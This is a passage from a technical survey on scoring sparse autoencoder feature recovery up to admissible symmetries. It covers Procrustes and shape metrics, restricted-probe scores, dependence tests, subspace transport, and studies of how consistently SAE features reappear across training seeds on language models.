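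- Predict the planted coefficients from the latents, using only the kinds of prediction that the list permits.
- Treat both dictionaries as collections of subspaces and measure the cost of moving one onto the other.

All four can ignore a rotation of C's axes. They differ in how they handle splitting and merging, which change the number of directions and don't belong to a group.

### The smallest distance over the class

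Let $\mathcal G$ be the set of admissible changes and $d$ an ordinary distance between dictionaries, such as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The distance up to $\mathcal G$ is

$$d_{\mathcal G}(W, D) = \min_{g \in \mathcal G} d(W,\, gD)$$

where $W$ is the learned dictionary and $gD$ is the planted basis after the change $g$. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use this construction to compare activations across networks. They prove that it is a metric on equivalence classes if $\mathcal G$ is a group and every change in it is an isometry, meaning that applying the change to two dictionaries doesn't alter the distance between them. The proof has three steps:

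- The distance is zero exactly when $W = gD$ for some $g$, so exactly when the two are equivalent.
- It is symmetric. Applying $g^{-1}$ to both sides gives $d(W, gD) = d(g^{-1}W, D)$, and $g^{-1}$ is also in the group.
- It satisfies the triangle inequality. Let $g$ be the best change for aligning $Z$ with $W$, and $h$ the best for aligning $D$ with $Z$. The combination $gh$ is in the group but may not be the best choice for aligning $D$ with $W$, so

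$$d_{\mathcal G}(W, D) \le d(W, ghD) \le d(W, gZ) + d(gZ, ghD) = d_{\mathcal G}(W, Z) + d_{\mathcal G}(Z, D)$$

The last step uses the isometry condition to remove $g$ from $d(gZ, ghD)$. By the triangle inequality, two training runs that are each within 0.3 of the planted basis are within 0.6 of each other, so if two runs are further apart than that, at least one is more than 0.3 from the planted basis.

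The best-known example is Procrustes alignment, in which $\mathcal G$ contains all rotations and reflections. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert W - DQ \rVert^2 = \lVert W \rVert^2 + \lVert D \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top D\, Q)$$

Only the last term depends on the orthogonal matrix $Q$. If $W^\top D = U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is $Q = VU^\top$, and the trace is then the sum of the singular values. According to Williams and colleagues, this takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ columns, as does finding the best permutation.

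Allowing all rotations and reflections is too permissive for the running example, because one combination turns $e_1, e_2$ into $p, q$. The right group exchanges A with B and rotates or reflects C's axes. It should also allow positive scaling of A and B, but scaling is not an isometry, so the distance can depend on which direction is rescaled. Suppose $x$ has length 3, $y$ has length 1, and the angle between them is 30 degrees. The closest multiple of $y$ is 1.5 away from $x$, but the closest multiple of $x$ is only 0.5 away from $y$. Giving every direction length 1 before the search fixes this. The Procrustes distance also depends on overall size, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, while the corresponding angle doesn't.

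Latents are also unlabeled, so the search has to find which of them represent C. It does this by reordering the latents of $W$ separately and applying only $\mathcal G$ to the planted basis. Adding every reordering of the four directions to $\mathcal G$ would allow too much, because a group must contain all combinations of its members. One such combination exchanges $e_1$ with $e_3$ and $e_2$ with $e_4$, rotates C's plane by 45 degrees, and then undoes the exchange. The result mixes A with B, which the group was supposed to exclude.

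The table gives the resulting distances. If two dictionaries differ in size, the calculation pads the smaller one with columns of zeros. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that Procrustes distances still satisfy the triangle inequality with this padding.

| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | Distance, correct group | Distance, all rotations |
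|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Line-mixed | No | 1.08 | 0 |
| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 0.41 |
| Merged | No | 1.26 | 1 |

With the correct group, the extra copy in the split dictionary adds a penalty of 1 because it has to match a column of zeros. Leaving out feature B also adds a penalty of 1. This construction therefore penalizes a duplicate as much as an omission, which is wrong if the generator's assumptions allow splitting.

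The isometry condition matters even when symmetry doesn't. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, define the error of a learned representation $\hat z$ as

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal H} \lvert \hat z - h(z) \rvert$$

where $\mathcal H$ contains all smooth invertible maps of the true variables $z$. Suppose the learned representation is a constant $c$ and carries no information. The map $h(z) = c + \delta z$ is invertible for every $\delta > 0$, and as $\delta$ shrinks, its distance from $c$ goes to zero. By this definition alone, a useless representation has no error. In their experiments, Li and colleagues instead report R² after aligning the learned variables with the true ones. If the fit predicts the true variables from the learned ones, a constant scores 0.

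### Quantities that the class cannot change

The search is unnecessary if there is a quantity that stays the same under every admissible change. For feature C, this is the projector onto its plane, because

$$e_3 e_3^\top + e_4 e_4^\top = u u^\top + v v^\top$$

For A and B, the quantity to compare is the direction itself, rescaled to length 1. The projector $e_1 e_1^\top$ would be too lenient because it is the same for $e_1$ and $-e_1$. C's projector is also slightly lenient, because it doesn't change if the latents for C have unequal lengths or aren't perpendicular. This is convenient for SAEs, whose latents are rarely perpendicular.

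Searching over equivalent representations and comparing invariants often give similar answers. *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, 2013) reviews both approaches for subspaces with principal angles $\theta_i$. The smallest distance over all choices of perpendicular unit axes is $2\sqrt{\sum_i \sin^2(\theta_i/2)}$, while comparing projectors gives the chordal distance defined earlier. For the earlier plane tilted by 30 degrees, these distances are 0.52 and 0.5. For Procrustes alignment, the two approaches can give exactly the same number. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the fact that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the matrices $WW^\top$ and $DD^\top$. Rotating the columns of $W$ doesn't change $WW^\top$.

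An invariant can also discard too much. *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions. II* (2015) compares dictionaries learned from solar images. It compares the subspaces that the whole dictionaries span rather than using an entry-by-entry distance, because two dictionaries may contain the same elements in a different order. This distance ignores order, but it also ignores every other change that preserves the span, including mixing A with B. That may be acceptable for helping to choose a dictionary size, as the paper does, but not for scoring feature recovery.

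Comparing projectors doesn't penalize splitting, because a second copy of $e_1$ doesn't change the span of A's latents. The merged latent's line is at a chordal distance of 0.71 from both A and B, so merging is penalized. But the projector alone doesn't prevent the same latent from counting for both features.

### Predictions that the class allows

R² from a linear probe doesn't penalize the line-mixed dictionary because the probe can combine latents freely. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, show how to restrict the probe. They study hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, in settings where each action affects only some of the variables. They note that the data can usually separate one object from another but can't determine the axes for an object's position. Similarly, the data can separate feature C from the other features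 but can't determine the axes within it.

They describe what remains undetermined by a pattern of zeros. After a suitable reordering, the true variables equal a matrix times the learned ones (plus constants), and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ must be zero if some action affects variable $i$ but not variable $j$. The invertible matrices with such a pattern form a group. If the running example had one action for each feature, the pattern would be

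$$\begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & * & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & * & * \\ 0 & 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix}$$

This class is slightly larger than the earlier admissible class, because the block for C may be any invertible matrix and the entries for A and B may be negative.

The pattern leads directly to a score, which Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien call $R_{\text{con}}$ and which *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) also uses. For each true variable, fit a linear regression that uses only the learned variables its row permits, and average the correlations between predicted and true values. If $R$ is the same average with no restriction, then

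$$\text{MCC} \le R_{\text{con}} \le R$$

because each score allows the regression more freedom than the one before. With equal variances for A and B, the two difficult dictionaries score as follows.

| Learned dictionary | MCC | $R_{\text{con}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane-rotated | 0.854 | 1 | 1 |
| Line-mixed | 0.854 | 0.854 | 1 |

Only $R_{\text{con}}$ accepts the first and rejects the second.

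The pattern doesn't have to be symmetric, which helps with absorption. In the earlier example, the parent fired on 25% of samples and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. If the generator's assumptions allow absorption, the parent's regression should be able to use the child's latent, but not the reverse:

$$\begin{pmatrix} * & * \\ 0 & * \end{pmatrix}$$

The absorbed dictionary then predicts both features perfectly. The line-mixed dictionary still fails, because the child has a correlation of only 0.70 with its better latent. An unrestricted regression would accept both dictionaries.

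The same approach works for nonlinear classes. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) scores recovery up to any invertible function of a single variable. For each true variable, the metric looks for a learned variable such that each predicts the other. Prediction in one direction isn't enough. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a learned variable equal to $a + 2b$ determines $a$, but $a$ doesn't determine the learned variable, which also depends on $b$.

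Whether these scores penalise splitting depends on how many latents each regression may use. If A is split between two latents and its regression may use both, the correlation is 1. If it may use only one, the correlation is 0.69 in the earlier example of two latents that take turns. The scores penalise merging in full only if each latent may be used for just one feature. Otherwise, the merged latent has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and B.

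### Testing the pattern of dependence

Yao and colleagues check a similar pattern with statistical tests. Their score, T-MEX, starts from a table $V$ in which $V_{ji} = 1$ if latent $j$ should depend on feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. For each pair, they test whether the latent still contains information about the feature once all the other features are known. The results fill a second table $\hat W$, and the score is the number of disagreements:

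$$\text{T-MEX} = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb 1\big[V_{ji} \ne \hat W_{ji}\big]$$

A lower score is better. Conditioning on the other features removes the distortion from correlated features. A latent that copies feature A correlates with everything that A correlates with, but once A is known, the latent gives no further information about the other features.

If the tests are perfect and the researcher treats C as one two-dimensional variable, the plane-rotated dictionary scores 0. The line-mixed dictionary scores 2, because $p$ and $q$ each depend on one feature too many. The merged dictionary scores 1. The split dictionary scores 0, and so does a dictionary without any latent for B, unless the researcher adds a row to $V$ for the missing latent.

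Real tests make mistakes. If each test raises a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ and detects a real dependence with probability at least $\beta$, Yao and colleagues prove that a correct representation has an expected score of at most

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{number of zeros in } V) + (1-\beta) \cdot (\text{number of ones in } V)$$

They applied this to the experiment described earlier, in which a latent should represent only one of three causal variables. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and perfect detection, the bound is 0.1. Over 50 simulated data sets, a well-trained model averaged 0.12, an undertrained model averaged 1.18, and a model with the other two variables deliberately mixed in scored 2 every time.

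The number of tests becomes a problem for large dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, with 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, would need 67 million tests, and a 5% error rate would produce more than three million false alarms. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing when the tests share samples. A count also treats a faint trace of another feature the same as an equal mixture. Overlapping directions probably leave such traces in many latents, and with enough samples the tests would flag them all. T-MEX also doesn't have all four properties that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

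### Transport between sets of subspaces

Soft matching, described earlier, ships weight between single directions. Chevallier and colleagues had already applied the same idea to subspaces. If the planted features are the subspaces $U_1, \dots, U_m$ and the learned ones are $V_1, \dots, V_{m'}$, the distance is

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \Big( \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(U_i, V_j)^p \Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac1m, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac1{m'}$$

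where $d$ is a distance between subspaces, such as the chordal distance. Any change of axes within a subspace leaves the result unchanged.

The running example has features of different dimensions, so $d$ should be Ye and Lim's stricter chordal distance, which counts every missing dimension as a right angle. With $p = 1$ and C's two latents treated as one subspace, the plane-rotated dictionary is at distance 0, the split one at 0.20, the line-mixed one at 0.47 and the merged one at 0.59. The split dictionary's distance is above 0 because the two copies of $e_1$ must together receive half of the total weight and A supplies only a third. If both copies are treated as one subspace, the distance is 0. In the merged dictionary, A and B can share one latent, but their angle to it adds to the distance, and some of their weight has to go to C's plane.

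They also consider the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any subspace in either collection to its nearest partner in the other. Adding copies of a subspace doesn't change this distance, and the line-mixed and merged dictionaries both score 0.71. With thousands of features, however, a single missing one would determine the result.

In a later paper, *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment*, Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif tested a version of the transport distance for single directions on 50 planted directions in 20 dimensions. Each of the 1,500 samples was a noisy sum of three of these directions. At the highest noise level, the usual count of directions recovered with a cosine of at least 0.99 stayed at zero throughout training. The transport distance still tracked the dictionary's progress, and noise hardly affected its values. It is therefore better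 for following training, but without a chance level it is hard to tell how much of the measured similarity is real recovery.

One remark in that paper, which sets every entry of $T$ to $1/(mm')$, is best ignored when implementing the distance. It would leave nothing to minimise, and the dictionary $e_1, \dots, e_4$ would be at distance 1.06 from itself.

Transport requires the learned subspaces as input. Chevallier and colleagues have them from the start, because each element of their dictionaries is a matrix whose columns span a subspace. SASA, the autoencoder with groups of latents, also provides them from the start. For an ordinary SAE, the researcher first has to decide which latents belong together.

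### A score for the running example

Parts of these constructions can be combined into a score that gives the right answer for all five dictionaries. It is an illustration assembled from published parts, not an established metric:

1. Give each planted feature its own group of latents. No latent may be in two groups, and a group's rank may not exceed the feature's dimension.
2. Compute the cosines of the principal angles between the group's span and the feature's subspace. If the group has too few dimensions, count each missing cosine as 0.
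3. Average the cosines for each feature, then average over features.
4. Choose the groups that make this average as high as possible.
5. Separately, report the surplus, which is the number of latents minus the total rank of all groups.

If feature $i$ has dimension $k_i$ and its group has principal angles $\theta_{i1}, \theta_{i2}, \dots$, the score is

$$S = \max_{\text{groups}} \; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k_i} \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} \cos\theta_{ij}$$

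For features with non-negative coefficients, such as A and B, the metric must use the ordinary cosine and set negative values to 0. All latents in these features' groups must point the same way.

| Learned dictionary | Admissible? | A | B | C | Score | Surplus latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and rescaled | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plane-rotated | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Line-mixed | No | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.805 | 0 |
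| Split | Depends on the assumptions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | No | 0.707 | 0 | 1 | 0.569 | 0 |

The split dictionary gets the full recovery score, and its surplus of one shows the duplicate. A researcher whose generator rules out splitting can count the duplicate as an error, while another can ignore it. A surplus can also be necessary. A basic SAE needs at least three latents to cover C's plane, so a complete answer has a surplus of at least one.

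The merged latent can be matched to either A or B, but the other feature then scores 0. If both features could share a latent, the merged dictionary would score 0.805, the same as the line-mixed one.

The limit on rank matters when there are spare latents. The earlier SAE with latents along $\pm h_1, \dots, \pm h_4$, none of which represents a planted feature, scores 0.569 with the limit. Without it, A and B could each be matched to one latent, at a cosine of 0.5, and C could be matched to the other six. Those six span the whole space, so C would reach 1 and the overall score would rise to 0.667.

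The score uses only directions, so it doesn't show whether the latents fire on the right samples. To check that, a researcher can keep the same groups and predict each feature's coefficients from its own group's activations, as in $R_{\text{con}}$.

### Searching over groups

If every feature has one dimension and gets one latent, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best groups quickly. It needs a fixed value for each pair of feature and latent, but when the feature is a plane, a latent's value depends on its partner. A latent along $e_4$ completes C's plane if its partner lies along $e_3$, but adds nothing if its partner also lies along $e_4$.

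Trying every assignment of latents to features works only for tiny examples. Each of $L$ latents can go to one of $N$ features or to none, which gives $(N+1)^L$ assignments. That is 256 for four latents and three features, but about $10^{865}$ for the 512 latents and 48 shapes that Bhalla and colleagues used. Matching even one four-dimensional shape means choosing among 2.8 billion groups of four latents.

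Matching latents to stored axes before grouping them is fast but unreliable. Suppose a dictionary contains $e_1, e_2, u, v$ and a stray latent $t = 0.6\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_3$. One-to-one matching pairs $e_3$ with $t$, at a cosine of 0.8, and $e_4$ with $u$ or $v$, at 0.71. C's group then scores only 0.84, even though $u$ and $v$ span C's plane exactly.

A better shortcut is to assign each latent to the feature whose subspace contains the largest share of the latent's squared length, then drop latents from any group whose rank is too high. The groups can't overlap, so the result is a valid score, though perhaps not the highest. Picking the best group for each feature separately, even if the groups overlap, gives an upper limit. If the two scores are equal, the search has found the best groups. For the merged dictionary they are 0.569 and 0.805, which suggests that the best groups for different features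 share latents.

### When the class is too large

Enlarging the class can raise a score but never lower it, because the search covers more versions of the truth. If the class includes every invertible linear map, the line-mixed dictionary gets a perfect score, but so does almost any other dictionary. Four random directions in four dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some invertible matrix maps the planted basis exactly onto them. The chance level then equals the maximum, and the score contains no information about recovery.

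The same thing happens with activations if there are too few samples. With 100 latents and 100 samples, a linear fit is almost always perfect on the samples it was fitted to, even for random activations. Testing the fit on new samples reveals this error but not the mixing of A with B, which is the same on every sample.

An equivalence class that is too small makes the metric fail correct dictionaries. The list of admissible changes should therefore come from the generator's assumptions and be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

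### A test protocol

A researcher with a generator can check a score before using it on any trained SAE:

1. Apply many random admissible changes to the planted basis. Each result must score 1, apart from rounding errors.
2. Apply changes that are not admissible, such as mixing two features, merging them, leaving one out, or reversing the direction of a non-negative feature. Each result must score less than 1.
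3. Compute the score for random dictionaries with the same number of latents and report it next to the real result. For scores that use activations, shuffle each latent's activations across samples.

The first test needs random changes because a convenient one may miss the problem. Rotating C's axes by 90 degrees only swaps them and flips a sign, so MCC stays at 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.854. The table shows the results of the first two tests for four scores. The first test uses rotations of C, and the second uses the line-mixed, merged and B-missing dictionaries.

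| Score | Lowest result for an admissible change | Highest result for an inadmissible change |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS over planted directions | 0.5 (C's axes rotated by 180 degrees, so both are reversed) | 0.854 |
| MCC | 0.854 | 1 |
| R² with a linear probe | 1 | 1 |
| Assembled score | 1 | 0.805 |

Only the assembled score passes both tests.

Inadmissible changes are also worth testing at gradually increasing sizes. Mixing A and B by 10 degrees lowers the assembled score only to 0.990, and mixing them by 22 degrees lowers it to 0.95. With thousands of features, an error in two of them would barely change the average, so the report should also include results for individual features.

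The chance level has to come from running the whole procedure on random dictionaries, including the search for groups, because choosing the best groups raises their scores too. By a rough estimate, four random directions in the running example score about 0.55 and three score about 0.45. The merged dictionary has three latents, so its score of 0.569 is only slightly better than chance, even though it represents C perfectly.

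## What do these scores show on real models, where nothing was planted?

A real language model has no planted directions to compare against, so researchers train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and treat the second dictionary as if it were the planted basis. Song and colleagues call the resulting score pairwise MCC. The matching works as before, and the choice of denominator no longer matters because both dictionaries are the same size.

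### Agreement between runs and agreement with a truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the representations from two training runs that both reach the lowest possible loss, $u$ the hidden variables that generated the data, and $\mathcal H$ a class of allowed transformations. A model is statistically identifiable, up to $\mathcal H$ and an error $\epsilon$, if every such pair of runs satisfies

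$$\lVert f - h \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal H$$

It is structurally identifiable if every such run satisfies

$$\lVert h \circ f - u \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal H$$

On a real model, $u$ is unknown, so a researcher can measure only agreement between runs. Runs that all match $u$ also match each other, with a somewhat larger error, provided the transformations can't stretch distances without limit. But runs can match each other without matching $u$.

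On real models, too, the score depends on which class of transformations is allowed. When Nelson, Fumero and colleagues aligned two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the average error was 0.219 times the representation's diameter if they allowed only reordering and sign flips. It fell to 0.150 with rotations and to 0.131 with any linear map.

The running example shows that pairwise MCC can be wrong in both directions.

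| First run | Second run | Pairwise MCC | Which runs are correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored axes | Plane-rotated | 0.854 | Both |
| Stored axes | Line-mixed | 0.854 | First only |
| Line-mixed | Line-mixed | 1 | Neither |
| Merged | Merged | 1 | Neither |

Trained SAEs can share errors too. The one-latent SAE in *Feature Hedging* learned a mixture of two features because of how often they fired together. That frequency doesn't depend on the seed, so a second run with a different seed should learn nearly the same mixture and agree almost perfectly with the first.

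A short calculation shows what agreement does imply. Suppose both runs learn a direction for the same planted feature $d$, each with cosine $c$ to it. Their errors point along unit vectors $n$ and $n'$ perpendicular to $d$, so the cosine between the two learned directions is

$$r = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\, n \cdot n'$$

If the errors are unrelated, $n \cdot n'$ is close to zero in a high-dimensional space and $r \approx c^2$. An agreement of 0.80 would then mean a recovery of about 0.89. If the errors are identical, $r$ is 1 however small $c$ is. If they are opposite, $r = 2c^2 - 1$, the lowest possible value for a given $c$. This means $c$ is at most $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, or 0.95 for $r = 0.80$. Agreement therefore puts an upper limit on recovery, but it guarantees a minimum only if the errors are unrelated. The upper limit applies only to features with a single correct direction, which excludes feature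 C.

Song and colleagues also computed pairwise MCC in the earlier synthetic tests. With 16 latents for 16 features, it was about the same as MCC against the planted directions. With 80 latents for 800 features, pairwise MCC was 0.60 and planted MCC was 0.75. If errors in different runs were unrelated, pairwise MCC would be roughly $0.75^2 = 0.56$. With 160 latents for 80 features, pairwise MCC was 0.77 and planted MCC was 0.95. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to the spare latents, which let different runs end up with different good matches for the same feature. Averaging also contributes, because the pairwise score includes the 80 surplus latents and the planted score leaves them out.

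They conclude that pairwise MCC works in practice as a lower bound on recovery. This held in these tests, but the last two rows of the table are counterexamples.

### How much do two runs share?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched latents between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

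Adding runs increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear description is no evidence that another run would find the same feature.

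The matching method made little difference. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they paired each latent with its closest counterpart instead of matching one-to-one, and most latents had the same partner under both methods. One-to-one matching matters on planted data because merged latents and unequal dictionary sizes are common. Two runs of the same SAE have dictionaries of equal size and probably similar proportions of merged latents, so the one-to-one constraint has less to correct.

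Song and colleagues report a more encouraging result, a pairwise MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, where chance is about 0.16. This conflicts less with the 42% figure than it seems to, because 0.80 is an average cosine and 42% is a share above a threshold. They also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each SAE design. Agreement depended strongly on frequency, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Latents that matched more closely also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.3 and the most distant 1.7.

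The studies disagree about which designs are stable. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation agree more than TopK SAEs, which fits the earlier finding in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that training was robust to a change of seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports Paulo and Belrose's result. On GPT-2, 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%), so it may be more stable partly because it leaves out what is hard to learn consistently. Rare latents may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because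 the standard SAE that Song and colleagues trained had many of them, which lowered its average agreement.

Allowing more latents to be active lowers agreement in several of these studies. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

### Similar directions, different activations

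Two runs can also learn the same directions but activate different latents on the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson and colleagues, therefore requires both directions and activations to agree under the same reordering and sign flips. For each input, they count the latents active in both runs and divide by the number active in either.

The four designs tested each have 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest activations by absolute value, so they can be negative. The third design adds a penalty that discourages overlap between latents that are active together, and the fourth also replaces the one-step encoder with a version that refines its output in five steps. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions with signed coefficients.

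| Design | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On Pythia, the TopK dictionaries look fairly consistent at 0.813, but their overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. Anyone who explains a model's behaviour by listing the active latents would get a substantially different list from the second run.

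The five-step encoder was almost perfectly consistent on synthetic data but the least consistent of the four on Pythia, where it also had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The generator may also contribute, because its signed coefficients put TopK at a disadvantage. With non-negative activations, TopK needs two latents per direction, and the SAE had only one.

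### Good reconstruction before stable features

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the model's predictions from reconstructed activations were already close to the reference with the smaller training sets. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 2.2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million vectors, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

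*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a more extreme case. With limited compute, the similarity between decoder directions was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give, even though reconstruction seemed to have converged.

Ghosh and colleagues also used a weaker criterion, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner, at any cosine. At 5 million vectors, 66.6% of latents met it. They take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early. Another explanation is that the SAEs had the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs they list as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

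The same problem may affect a study of pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that only 1 to 4% of latents matched between two seeds on the same model, but 50 to 80% matched between an SAE for the original model and one for a lightly pruned version. They explain the difference by saying that pruning leaves most features intact. But it would be strange if changing the model mattered so much less than changing the seed. They used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons across models, so if both SAEs started from seed 0, the shared starting weights could account for much of the agreement. They also trained on only 1.5 million tokens, which gave the latents little data to move them away from their starting weights.

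Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs. Its developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

More data can't remove every disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a run on a fixed fraction of the data and a run on all of it converge to the same features. But their proof requires all the best solutions to share one set of directions up to order, and feature C breaks this assumption.

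### Do tests that work on planted data work on real models?

Chanin checked three standard tests against the planted directions on his 35 synthetic SAEs. In probing, a classifier has to detect a feature, or a combination of features, from a few latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the deletion test from the introduction that gave a perfect answer too low a score. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks that related classes are unaffected. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC, where MCC is computed against the planted directions. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

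| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks recovery reasonably well. TPP scores are unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 latents, and SCR gives higher scores to the worse SAEs when it deletes 500 latents.

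TPP and SCR failed on a real model, as they had on planted data. When Chanin ran both tests repeatedly during SAE training on Gemma-2-2B, the scores with 500 deleted latents fell as training went on. Taken at face value, the falling scores would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

A good result on planted data is weaker evidence. When Chanin varied the synthetic generator, the correlation between MCC and SCR with 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who tried only one generator could have approved or rejected the test depending on which one they used. He says that even a test that passes all his checks may be wrong on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark is realistic because it reproduces several patterns known from real SAEs, such as good reconstruction with poor latents. These matches make it more plausible that other results will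 transfer, but a ranking can still reverse, as it did with the five-step encoder.

Even a valid test may be too noisy to distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each. On several tests, including SCR with 10 deleted latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction.

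Chanin's audit doesn't include pairwise MCC. The evidence that this score tracks recovery comes mainly from the small experiments by Song and colleagues. The planted features in those experiments have no hierarchy, so the experiments don't cover absorption, one of the errors that separate runs are most likely to share.

### Arbitrary features or one geometry?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way, but that its latents are not a list of the features the model really uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss function, which has many local optima. On this view, a latent that appears in only one run is largely a result of that run's random initialization.

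Others see the differences between runs as different descriptions of the same thing. Bhalla and colleagues expect runs to divide a curved shape differently even when each division is valid. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 10% of latents were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Still, the directions of these latents spanned a similar subspace in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others.

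However, the shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average vector. The stable latents span a larger space, at about 80%, but some of that difference may be because there are five times as many stable latents.

To test their explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. SAEs from separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. They conclude that SAEs from different runs learn different bases for the same plane.

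This case differs from feature C's equivalence because the data single out the planted directions. In about a third of the samples, exactly one of the 20 features in the plane is active, and subtracting the other seven features leaves one of 20 fixed points. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the directions by clustering such samples. Their experiment shows that SAEs can find a subspace and still miss the features inside it, so the disagreement between runs is an error rather than a harmless choice of axes. They say they haven't shown where all unstable latents in real models come from.

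Which view is right may depend on how the data are spread within each subspace. Two runs can both be right if they return different axes for an evenly filled circle of hues, but not if they return different directions for seven separate weekdays.

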